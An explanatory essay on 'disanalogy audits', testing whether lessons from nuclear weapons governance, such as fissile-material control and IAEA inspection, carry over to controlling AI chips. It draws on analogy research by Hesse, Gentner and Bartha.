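# Disanalogy audits for judging whether a technology precedent applies to AI

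## What a disanalogy audit is and what it tests

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the history of an earlier technology. One common argument starts from nuclear weapons. A bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Governments have controlled that material closely for decades, which is partly why few countries have the bomb. The most capable AI systems also need a scarce input, very large numbers of specialised computer chips. Proponents conclude that governments could limit who builds such systems by controlling the chips.

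A disanalogy audit is a check on this kind of argument. The auditor lists the known differences between the earlier technology and AI (the disanalogies) and asks whether any of them undermines the argument's conclusion. The precedent is the past technology together with the episode in its governance from which someone draws a lesson, here nuclear weapons and the control of fissile material. The target is the case the lesson is applied to, here advanced AI. The lesson is the specific claim carried over from the precedent to the target, here that controlling a scarce input limits who can build the technology.

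In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare the production of nuclear material with the production of AI models, stage by stage. Miners dig uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or, with more enrichment, into bomb material. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models. Both chains are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them. Nuclear officials do this largely by keeping and checking records of who makes the material, where it goes and what happens to it. They also use export controls, inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that officials might similarly track advanced chips from factory to data centre. They partly credit the nuclear measures for the slow spread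 of nuclear weapons, and they call their own analogy imperfect.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime. It proposes extending them into a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would track their own chips and restrict non-members' access to the most advanced ones.

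### Nuclear precedents in AI policy

Three nuclear precedents recur in these debates. The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and tested one in July 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to accept IAEA safeguards, while the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and not to pass weapons on.

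The IAEA became a talking point in AI policy in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited its creation as a precedent before the US Senate. The same month, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). *Governance of superintelligence* says that the world will probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The proposed authority would have power over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their systems. The three added that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable.

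More recent examples come from the United Nations. On 16 September 2026, a candidate for secretary-general called for rules on AI like those on nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). On 24 November, the sitting secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that AI companies must answer for what they build. He said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

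These speakers draw different lessons from the past. Altman and colleagues want an international inspectorate. Guterres's lesson is about the accountability of manufacturers, and whether it holds depends on how airlines, drug makers and reactor builders came to answer for their products. The phrase "like nuclear weapons" could mean inspection, a ban on transfers, secrecy or negotiated limits on numbers, each with its own history. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reported in July that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had come out against global control over AI. That need not contradict the OpenAI proposal. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities but does not own or run them, so somebody could oppose global control of AI and still want inspectors. Unless speakers state the lesson they draw, it is hard to tell whether two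 people who invoke the same agency disagree.

Researchers use the nuclear precedent in equally varied ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for guidance on AI and sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation. Some use evidence from the 1940s to examine whether scientists can keep a discovery secret. Others study nuclear liability law or how power plants report accidents.

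### The form of an argument from analogy

All of these arguments have a common shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives it as follows, with S for the source (the precedent) and T for the target:

1. People already know that S and T share some features.
2. Something else, Q, is true of S.
3. So Q, or a close counterpart Q*, should be true of T as well.

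In the opening argument, the shared features include the need for a scarce and costly input. Q is the fact that control of this input limited who could build the earlier technology, and Q* is the corresponding claim about chips. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument can at most make Q* plausible. Some philosophers treat plausibility as a matter of degree, like a probability. Others call an idea plausible if it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. A precedent can meet the second standard much more easily, and a proposal to study chip controls needs less support than a proposal to rely on them.

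The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of statements that people accept as true of both cases. The negative analogy is the list of accepted differences, including features found only in the precedent or only in the target. The neutral analogy contains accepted facts about the precedent for which nobody yet knows whether a counterpart holds in the target. The lesson starts in this neutral group, because people who already knew that chip control would work would not need to argue from uranium.

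In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. The table below lays out the opening argument the same way, with Keynes's terms at the side. Most of the entries come from Sastry and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists much the same parallels and several of the same differences.

| Keynes's term | Nuclear weapons (precedent) | Advanced AI (target) |
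|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training a leading model needs advanced chips |
| Positive analogy | Enrichment takes large investments | Chip-making takes large investments |
| Positive analogy | Inspectors can measure the amount of uranium and its enrichment | Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance |
| Positive analogy | Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers | Some steps in chip production have a single supplier |
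| Negative analogy | The material is radioactive, so detectors at borders can find it | Chips are not radioactive |
| Negative analogy | Weapon designs are often not enough to build a bomb | A released model lets others skip the training |
| Neutral analogy | Many states accept international inspectors at nuclear sites | Unknown: whether states would accept them at data centres |
| Lesson | Control of fissile material limited who could build the bomb | Control of chips would limit who can build the most capable AI |

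Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal. These are the likenesses and differences between the cases, such as uranium being costly to enrich and chips being costly to make. The relations within a column are vertical, and they connect the facts of one case to each other. In the nuclear column, roughly, a bomb requires fissile material, and making that material takes large plants and a long time. Officials can therefore find the plants and keep account of what they produce, so a government that wants a bomb has trouble getting the material unnoticed. This chain of causes is the mechanism the lesson relies on. One of Hesse's conditions for a good analogy concerns these vertical links. Close resemblances across a row give little support if they played no part in producing the outcome.

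Filling in the table also requires deciding what corresponds to what. The opening argument compares chips to fissile material. Sastry and colleagues point out that this is inexact, because chips do the processing, whereas fissile material is what gets processed. In their closer comparison, a chip resembles a single centrifuge, one of the machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The uranium would then correspond to data. The choice affects which part of nuclear history is relevant. If chips are like uranium, the relevant precedent is the accounting of material. If they are like centrifuges, it is the effort to limit enrichment capacity. That effort has also been central to non-proliferation, because a state's enrichment capacity largely determines how quickly it could produce enough uranium for one weapon.

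An audit can also get the precedent wrong. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses lay, and that the thresholds in use came out of long political, legal and technical negotiation. If so, critics are partly mistaken about the precedent when they say, as they sometimes do, that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none, and the negative analogy should not list this difference as it stands. Röhrlich also calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority. An audit that relies on the familiar version of events could reject a sound lesson or approve one that nuclear history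 does not support.

### One lesson at a time

Whether a difference between AI and nuclear technology weakens a proposal depends on what the proposal takes from the nuclear case. An audit therefore tests differences against a specific proposal rather than judging whether the two technologies are alike overall. That broader question has no useful answer, because any two technologies are alike and different in countless ways. Critics quoted in Hatz's review reject nuclear-inspired proposals because they think the two domains are too far apart. For example, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. This difference is real, but it does not by itself show that a particular proposal fails.

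The same difference may be a critical disanalogy for one lesson, because it removes or blocks a step in the mechanism, and irrelevant to another lesson from the same precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that non-proliferation in AI policy usually means keeping chips from spreading, but it also considers keeping research ideas from spreading. For that it cites a different nuclear precedent, the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. The table's entry that chips are not radioactive matters to the lesson about chips, because officials use border detectors to catch smuggled nuclear material, but it has no bearing on whether a government can classify an idea.

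"Disanalogy audit" is a descriptive label for this kind of checking, not an established protocol. Hatz found that methods in the nuclear literature "vary considerably", from close studies of a single treaty to loose framing of a policy argument. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a related "diagnostic" framework for comparisons between generative AI and older technologies such as the printing press. They complain that people rarely say which property the comparison is based on. Someone who calls AI a new printing press may mean that it spreads text widely, that it unsettles established authorities on knowledge, or that it changes culture quickly, and each meaning suggests a different policy. Their framework covers cultural effects rather than arms control, but a disanalogy audit requires the same precision.

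An audit can end in one of five ways. The chip lesson can illustrate all of them, depending on what one supposes about the facts:

- Keep the lesson. The differences leave the mechanism intact. Chips emit no radiation, but suppose that serial numbers and site visits tracked them well enough anyway.
- Amend it. The mechanism works only in part, or only for a time. If controls held some developers back for a few years while computing became cheaper, the lesson would have to say that controlling a scarce input delays access.
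- Reverse it. The same measure has the opposite effect in the target. Sastry and colleagues observe that American export controls encourage other countries to build a chip supply chain without American parts. If the controls ended up multiplying suppliers, they would widen the access they were meant to narrow.
- Drop it. A difference takes away a step that the mechanism cannot do without. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If they always did so for their best models, control of the chips needed for training would no longer decide who had the technology.
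- Leave it undecided. The answer depends on something nobody yet knows, such as whether governments would let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Dropping a lesson removes one reason for a policy but leaves open whether the policy would work. Even if the history of uranium gave a government no grounds for controlling chips, it could still have good grounds based on evidence about chips and the companies that buy them.

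## How people compare two cases and which differences they notice

An auditor who compares nuclear weapons with AI has to decide what corresponds to what, such as whether a chip is more like uranium or more like a centrifuge. People make these decisions whenever they compare two things, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied this process for decades, and their experiments suggest which differences an auditor is likely to overlook and which precedents are likely to come to mind.

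### Structure-mapping theory

*Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), proposed that people understand an analogy by matching the relations within one case to those within the other. A relation connects two or more things, as in "the fox chases the hare", while an attribute describes a single thing, as in "the fox is red". Hesse's vertical links, which join the facts within one column of her table, are relations in this sense. Psychologists call the familiar case the base, which in a policy argument is the precedent.

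Gentner and Forbus (2025) explain the matching rules with an example in which Fido chased Fluffy and Fluffy chased Squeaky. A reader matches the two acts of chasing, and must then match chaser with chaser and chased with chased, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy, and Fluffy to Squeaky. Parallel connectivity is the rule that if two relations match, the things they connect must match too. Another rule, one-to-one correspondence, allows each item at most one partner, so Fluffy in the first event cannot also pair with Fluffy in the second, even though it is the same animal.

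The example also shows that the theory focuses on relations. Fido and Fluffy correspond if they play the same role, even if they don't look alike.

Any two cases share many relations, and people ignore most of them. According to structure-mapping theory, people prefer to match systems of connected relations rather than isolated ones, a preference called systematicity. The connections are often causal. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, remark that people care little for analogies that collect coincidences, however many there are. The theory describes what people prefer, and whether that preference also picks out good arguments is disputed.

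Once people have matched two systems, they tend to use the more familiar one to fill gaps in the other. If Fluffy hid because Fido gave chase, then perhaps Squeaky hid as well. Gentner calls such a guess a candidate inference, and people have to check it separately against the facts of the new case.

Gentner and Markman's main historical example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who suspected that a power from the sun moved the planets. He compared this power to light, which travels unseen from a lamp to the thing it illuminates and weakens with distance because it spreads over a larger area. Kepler inferred that the sun's power did the same. He also asked whether something could eclipse the power, as the moon eclipses sunlight. He decided that nothing could, and concluded that the power was not light. This disanalogy did not count against his inference that the power weakens as it spreads.

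The argument for chip controls follows the same pattern. The AI column has the start of the nuclear causal chain but not the end. A reader who has matched the two columns will readily fill in the end, but the ease of doing so isn't evidence that chip controls would work.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Gentner and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program in 1986, the Structure-Mapping Engine. Gentner and Forbus describe its operation on an analogy that explains heat by means of water. The program receives each case as a list of statements. In simplified form, the list for water reads:

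- The pressure in the beaker is greater than the pressure in the vial.
- Water flows from the beaker to the vial through a pipe.
- The difference in pressure causes the flow.
- The diameter of the beaker is greater than the diameter of the vial.
- Water is a liquid.

The list for heat is shorter:

- The temperature of the coffee is greater than the temperature of the ice cube.
- Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through a metal bar.
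- Coffee is a liquid.

Nothing in the heat list gives a cause for the flow.

In stage 1 the program pairs all statements that use the same term, even if the pairings contradict each other. The "greater than" statement about temperature pairs with the one about pressure and also with the one about diameter. Pairing the two statements about flow makes water correspond to heat, and pairing the two about liquids makes water correspond to coffee. These pairings are inconsistent because water cannot correspond to both.

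Stage 2 gathers the pairings into clusters that contain no contradictions. Stage 3 merges compatible clusters into one or a few overall mappings, and adds any candidate inferences. The program also scores each mapping. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, printed the output of an early version for this example, under rules that also let it match plain attributes such as being a liquid:

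| Main match | What corresponds | Score | Candidate inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature | Beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, pipe with bar | 6.99 | The difference in temperature causes the heat to flow |
| Diameter with temperature | Beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube | 3.94 | None |
| Liquid with liquid | Water with coffee | 2.44 | None |

The pressure mapping scores highest because it covers the largest connected set of relations. The scoring favours such sets, a preference called systematicity, by passing 80 per cent of each match's support down to the matches beneath it. A match under many layers of relations therefore collects more support than an isolated one.

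The winning inference is correct, but the program can't verify it, because it has no information about water or heat beyond the two lists and scores only their form. The mapping would score 6.99 even if temperature had nothing to do with the flow of heat. Falkenhainer and colleagues therefore call each candidate inference a "surmise" that some other method has to test. An inference from a well-matched pair of columns in a policy paper needs the same kind of test.

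### Differences with and without a counterpart

Matching two cases also affects which differences people see. Gentner and Markman describe two pictures, one of a boy looking at a snake and the other of a boy looking at a fish. The snake and the fish are an alignable difference because they play the same part, the pet the boy is looking at. The snake picture also contains a dog, which is a nonalignable difference because nothing in the fish picture corresponds to it. Uranium and chips are an alignable difference because each is the scarce input to its technology.

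According to the theory, people find alignable differences more easily. Similar things have more in common, so there are more places for alignable differences to occur, and people should find it easier to name a difference between two similar things than between two dissimilar ones. This is counterintuitive, because dissimilar things have more differences to choose from.

*Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) tested this with 32 psychology students. Each student received a page of 40 word pairs, half similar (hotel and motel) and half dissimilar (piano and furnace). The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could. The experimenters warned them that they would not finish and told them to do the easiest pairs first. A difference counted as alignable if the student contrasted two properties ("a hotel is expensive; a motel is cheap")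 or made an explicit comparison. Plain denials, such as that people read magazines but not kittens, generally counted as nonalignable.

On average, the students listed differences for 11.4 similar pairs and 5.9 dissimilar ones. They listed alignable differences for 9.0 similar pairs and 3.9 dissimilar ones, which accounts for almost all of the gap.

The students might have paid more attention to the similar pairs, so Gentner and Markman ran the experiment again with 48 students, giving half only similar pairs and the other half only dissimilar pairs. The advantage for similar pairs shrank but remained.

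| Average number of differences listed | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| Experiment 1, nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Experiment 1, total | 11.44 | 5.88 |
| Experiment 2, alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| Experiment 2, nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |
| Experiment 2, total | 18.42 | 13.79 |

The rows on nonalignable differences are probably the most useful for audits. Students listed between two and three nonalignable differences in every condition. Even for pairs with very little to align, such as piano and furnace, about two thirds of the differences they listed were alignable in the first experiment, and over four fifths were in the second.

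The instructions may partly explain this. Students who do the easiest pairs first will write down whatever comes quickly, and Gentner and Markman accept that dissimilar pairs might be the easier ones under other instructions. In one of their earlier studies, people who listed both commonalities and differences gave more nonalignable differences for dissimilar pairs than for similar pairs, although alignable differences were still more common overall.

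The preference may affect what people remember and how they choose, as well as what they write down. Markman and Gentner had people compare pairs of pictures and later tested their memory, using figures from the pictures as prompts. Figures that had been alignable differences worked better. In a 1974 study that Gentner and Markman cite, Slovic and MacPhillamy asked people to compare two students. Each student had one score from a test both had taken and one from a test only that student had taken. People consistently gave more weight to the shared test.

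Psychologists disagree about whether alignable differences also make two things seem less alike. In a 1996 picture study by Markman and Gentner, the original scene showed a man shooting an arrow at a target. One altered scene added a bird, which is a nonalignable difference. Another showed the man shooting at the bird, with the target moved to a tree behind him. This is an alignable difference, because what he was aiming at had changed. People judged the scene with the added bird to be closer to the original. Moving the target could have influenced their judgments, but Gentner and Markman report that another variant of the study avoids this problem.

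Estes and Hasson (2004), in *The importance of being nonalignable*, found instead that nonalignable differences between geometric figures had a larger effect than alignable ones on judgements of similarity and of difference. Context also changed how much a given difference counted. Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005), in *Clarifying the role of alignability in similarity comparisons*, replied by defending the theory, again using scenes. The dispute does not affect the results of the listing experiments, because those measured which differences people produce. But it does mean that it is not safe to assume a nonalignable difference will count for little once somebody has pointed it out.

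None of these people were comparing technologies, and a student with five minutes is in a different position from an analyst with a month, so applying the findings to audits is an inference from laboratory work. An auditor who lists nuclear weapons and AI side by side will probably favour differences that have an entry in both columns, such as who builds the technology. Governments built the bomb, while private companies build most of the leading AI models. The auditor can more easily miss a feature of one technology that has no counterpart in the other, such as the goals that some AI systems pursue.

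People do notice some nonalignable differences. Published comparisons mention that chips are not radioactive, which is nonalignable by the 1994 scoring rule. But that observation starts from a well-known fact about uranium. Someone who goes through the facts of the precedent one by one will find the features that AI lacks, but could finish without thinking of a feature that only AI has.

### Which facts people carry over

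When people draw a lesson from one case for another, they carry over only some of the facts. Gentner, in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, gives the example of the dog Lassie, who has brown eyes and rescues the boy Timmy because she loves him. People who are then told that Timmy rescued Fluffy infer that Timmy loves Fluffy, but infer nothing about Timmy's eyes.

Clement and Gentner (1989), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, a report that became a journal article in 1991, studied this selectivity in three experiments. They wrote pairs of stories about invented creatures and machines, so that readers could not rely on what they already knew. One story describes the Tams, who live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. It contains two key facts, each with its own cause:

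- The Tams sometimes stop using their underbellies, because they run out of minerals in one spot and have to move.
- A grown Tam's underbelly does not work on a new rock, because it has adapted to the old one.

The matching story describes robots that gather data from planets with probes. In one version, the robots run out of data in one place and have to move, which parallels the cause of the first key fact about the Tams. The robots' probes are also too delicate to survive a flight to another planet, which has no parallel among the Tams. In a second version, the probes adapt to one planet, which does have a parallel among the Tams, but the robots sometimes stop using them because of overheating, which does not.

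In the first experiment, both stories included the key facts, and people judged which match belonged to the analogy. They preferred the fact whose cause also matched. In the prediction experiments, Clement and Gentner removed the key facts from the robot story and asked people to predict something new about the robots. According to Gentner and Markman's later review, people predicted the fact with the matching cause more than twice as often as the other. A difference in how interesting the facts were is unlikely to explain this, because each fact had the matching cause in one of the two versions.

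This is fairly encouraging for anyone who draws lessons from history. Without any training in the theory, people tended to carry over a fact when the new case contained its cause, which is roughly what an auditor wants when checking a lesson against its mechanism. However, the stories stated each cause outright, while real precedents have rival explanations, as Röhrlich's objection to the familiar story of Hiroshima illustrates. People who reason this way will still go wrong if they have the cause wrong.

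People may also rely too heavily on tidy accounts. Gentner and Markman describe experiments by Bowdle and Gentner that used pairs of passages, one more causally coherent than the other. People preferred to use the more coherent passage as the base for comparison, and they drew more inferences from it to the other passage than the other way round. If the same holds in policy, people would draw more lessons from a tidy history than from a messy one, even if the tidiness comes from how it was told.

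### Which cases come to mind

The people in these experiments had both cases in front of them. Someone looking for a precedent for AI usually has to recall one, and recall seems to depend on a different kind of similarity.

In a study that Gentner describes, people read a set of stories and later saw new ones. Some of the new stories shared surface features with an old story (its characters and objects), while others shared its causal structure. People were two to five times more likely to recall an old story that shared only surface features than one that shared only structure. Yet they recognised the useful parallels when they rated the pairs, preferring those with a shared structure and giving low marks to surface matches, even ones they had recalled themselves.

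In Gick and Holyoak's well-known tumour experiment, most people who had read a helpful story remembered it but didn't connect it to the problem until they were told to think back to it. In the problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a beam strong enough to do so would also kill the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10 per cent of people thought of this unaided. About 30 per cent did after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, and this rose to between 80 and 90 per cent when the experimenters told them to think back to the story.

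Critics objected that stories handed out in a laboratory are a poor test of everyday memory, and that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to persuade somebody. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports a study by Trench and Minervino that answers much of this criticism. They used popular films that the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a new situation that paralleled a scene in one of the films and had to come up with a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70 per cent of participants when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and by 30 per cent when it did not.

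The task in the film study resembles an advocate's search for a precedent. The study suggests, though this is again an inference from the laboratory, that the first precedent to come to mind is poorly chosen. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both involve famous scientists, enormous budgets, rivalry between great powers and talk of catastrophe. These surface features could bring the bomb to mind whether or not anything in its governance would transfer to AI. A less dramatic case with a closer mechanism, perhaps from banking or public health, could go unmentioned because it doesn't look like AI on the surface.

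The nuclear precedent may still be a good one. Gentner points out that in ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike, so a surface match can come with a useful structural match. Expertise also helps. In a study by Novick, people with mathematical training recalled fewer misleading problems than beginners did and rejected them faster. Historians of regulation may have a similar advantage over people who know one famous case. Still, everybody thinking of the same precedent is weak evidence that it is the right one.

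### The reasoner's purpose

Structure-mapping theory explains a comparison mainly by the form of people's knowledge. The psychologist Keith Holyoak put more weight on people's goals, and in 1985 he defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. In 1989 Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard combined this idea with the structural rules in their multiconstraint theory. In this theory, structure, similarity of meaning and the reasoner's purpose all influence the mapping at once, but none is an absolute requirement. The Structure-Mapping Engine instead requires structural consistency (Gentner and Markman, 2005).

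Gentner acknowledges evidence that people's goals influence how they compare cases. Spellman and Holyoak showed in 1996 that when an analogy allows two mappings, people choose the one whose inferences serve their goals. The remaining dispute is largely about whether goals steer the matching itself or affect only how people describe the cases beforehand and which result they pick afterwards.

Falkenhainer, one of the engine's creators, came to think that structure was not enough. In *Analogy in Context* (1990), he observes that an icicle is like a knife to somebody planning a murder and like an ice cube to somebody packing an ice chest. He also compares two thermostats. In one, a coil senses the temperature and a separate valve controls the gas. In the other, a single metal rod does both jobs. One-to-one correspondence would let the rod match only the coil or the valve, although both matches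 are right. A program that rewards large structures might even match the coil with a spring in the other thermostat because both are springs, although that spring only keeps a dial steady. Falkenhainer's remedy is to ask what role each part plays in what needs explaining, and to allow a part more than one match if it has more than one role.

Chips resemble uranium as an input and centrifuges as processing capacity. Under strict one-to-one matching, an auditor has to pick one. If the purpose of the comparison determines the mapping, the auditor can match chips to uranium for a proposal to ration inputs and to centrifuges for a proposal to limit processing capacity. This gives a psychological reason for stating the precedent's lesson before filling in the audit's columns.

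People's goals can also distort how they compare cases. Gentner observes that when people know little or disagree about the facts, as in politics, an inference's relevance to their goals may matter more than its truth. A supporter of chip controls has a motive to match chips with uranium, and an opponent to match them with something governments failed to contain. Both can produce a consistent mapping, and an auditor who shares the proposer's aims is likely to find the proposer's mapping natural.

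## Which differences bear on a lesson

An auditor comparing nuclear weapons with AI can list an almost unlimited number of differences. Most will have no effect on a given lesson, a few may invalidate it, and some may strengthen it. Counting the differences is the oldest way to judge such a list, but it does not work.

### Why counting fails

Logic textbooks commonly teach that an analogy gets stronger as the two cases share more features and differ in fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Aristotle. David Hume held that every departure from similarity reduces the evidence proportionately. In 1843 John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in some further property is 0.9, as long as people already know a good deal about both.

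The score depends on how someone divides the features into a list. Suppose nuclear weapons and AI share nine features and differ in one, which is that an AI model is software. Mill's method gives a score of 0.9. A critic could split that difference into four by saying that people can copy a model, send it abroad, store it cheaply and modify it. The score would then fall to nine out of thirteen, or about 0.69, even though nobody has learned anything new.

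Mill's reasoning also treats the known features as a fair sample of all the features. The economist Roy Harrod made this explicit in 1956, in effect comparing known features to balls drawn at random from an urn. But people who compare technologies don't pick features at random, since advocates of a precedent tend to list similarities and critics tend to list differences.

Even an honest and complete count would go wrong, because many features have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an absurd example in 1964. Two swans can have the same colour, and two line segments can have the same length. These relations share a logical form:

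- Every swan has the same colour as itself.
- If one swan has the same colour as another, the second has the same colour as the first.
- If swan A matches swan B, and B matches C, then A matches C.

All of this is also true of line segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that line segments of the same length do too. The shared features give the inference no support, because they don't explain why swans flock.

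Differences can be just as irrelevant. For example, the radioactivity of uranium doesn't matter when the lesson is about secret research. Textbooks do say to consider only relevant similarities and differences, but it is hard to explain what makes a difference relevant.

### Hesse's conditions

Mary Hesse, who devised the two-column table for analogies, used causes to decide which differences matter. Two of her 1966 conditions are relevant here. Her causal condition requires that, in the precedent, the features both cases share are causally connected to the feature someone wants to carry over. It also requires that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kinds of causes could operate in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition rules out an analogy if the known differences include an essential property or causal relation of the precedent. She did not define "essential",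 but she suggested that a property is essential if it is closely causally linked to the shared features.

The causal condition rules out the swan example, but it may be too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity people could produce in a laboratory, such as the colour of the light, the crooked path and the noise. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to metal points, and Franklin thought lightning probably was too. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made," although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth and had only a long list of properties that went together.

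Franklin needed only enough support to justify an experiment. People who propose a treaty or a licensing system usually can't test it first, so they have more reason to look for a mechanism.

The problem with the second condition is that it applies to the analogy as a whole, whatever conclusion someone draws from it. Physicists once understood heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, much as in the Structure-Mapping Engine's example. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat, unlike a flowing fluid, is not conserved, because it can turn into mechanical work. Hesse thought conservation was so central to the theory of fluid flow that this discovery made the whole analogy unacceptable.

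That verdict is too sweeping. The discovery defeats the inference that the total amount of heat stays the same. But heat still flows from hotter things to colder ones, as water flows from high pressure to low, and that inference never relied on conservation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection using rectangles and boxes. Rectangles are flat and boxes are solid, which looks like an essential difference, yet some facts about rectangles are a good guide to facts about boxes.

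### Bartha's articulation model

The philosopher Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, defends a model that begins with the conclusion. It imagines an enthusiastic advocate who presents an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate has to meet two requirements:

- **Prior association.** The advocate must state clearly how, in the precedent, the shared features are connected to the feature that the argument carries over.
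- **Potential for generalization.** There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

The connection can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so the model can accommodate Franklin's argument. In a lesson about governance, the connection is nearly always a cause, so meeting the first requirement means stating the mechanism.

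The critic can use a clear statement of the mechanism to identify the features essential to it, which Bartha calls critical factors. For each one, the critic asks whether the target has a counterpart and answers yes, no or unknown. The lesson passes if at least one answer is yes and none is no. Each "no" marks a critical disanalogy, a difference that removes or blocks a step in the mechanism. The critic can ignore all other differences, however striking.

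Rectangles and boxes show how this works. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Now suppose that somebody builds box-shaped frames out of a fixed length of wire, so that the twelve edges always have the same total length. By analogy, the cube should enclose the largest volume. To assess this conjecture, the critic first needs a proof of the result for rectangles, and then checks what the proof relies on:

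| What the proof uses | Rectangle | Box |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed total | x + y = c | x + y + z = c |
| A formula for the size | Area = xy | Volume = xyz |
| The formula after substitution | x(c − x) | xy(c − x − y) |
| A test for the maximum | A theorem about functions of one variable | A theorem about functions of two variables |
| Result | x = y = c/2, a square | Conjecture: x = y = z = c/3, a cube |

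Each element of the proof, including the theorem, has a counterpart, so the extra dimension is not a critical disanalogy. The conjecture is plausible, and the calculation shows that it is true.

Removing the four wires around the top of the frame defeats the argument, though it seems a much smaller change than adding a dimension. The proof for rectangles relies on width and height using up the perimeter at the same rate. In the topless frame, an extra centimetre of width uses two centimetres of wire, while an extra centimetre of height uses four. With 12 metres of wire, a topless cube encloses 3.375 cubic metres, but a topless frame 2 metres wide, 2 metres deep and 1 metre high encloses 4.

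A critical factor can also be the absence of something. Control of fissile material limited who could build the bomb partly because nobody could make a second bomb by copying a file. Ease of copying is a nonalignable difference, so someone listing facts about uranium could easily omit it. An advocate who states a mechanism should therefore say what had to be absent for it to work, as well as what had to be present.

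Passing Bartha's test makes a lesson plausible only in the weaker sense, as an idea that deserves investigation. A lesson can pass with one confirmed factor even if all the others are unknown. A government about to rely on a lesson would want a "yes" for every step.

Todd Davies and Stuart Russell set a much higher standard in the 1980s. They considered cases in which people already know everything that an outcome depends on. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all of these must have the same value to that buyer, and no other difference between them can matter. This account of irrelevance is clear, but it requires a complete list of the relevant factors, and nobody has one for the spread of nuclear weapons. Medical researchers who test drugs on animals don't have a complete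 list either, and they run the tests partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted.

### Differences that strengthen a lesson

The textbook rule also fails because some differences count in a lesson's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests by analogy that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer, and in that respect less like Antarctica. Cold makes life harder, so if microbes survive in Antarctica despite it, the warmer Mars of the past was a better place for them than Mars is now. A method that rewards overall likeness, or systematicity, wrongly ranks present-day Mars above the Mars of the past.

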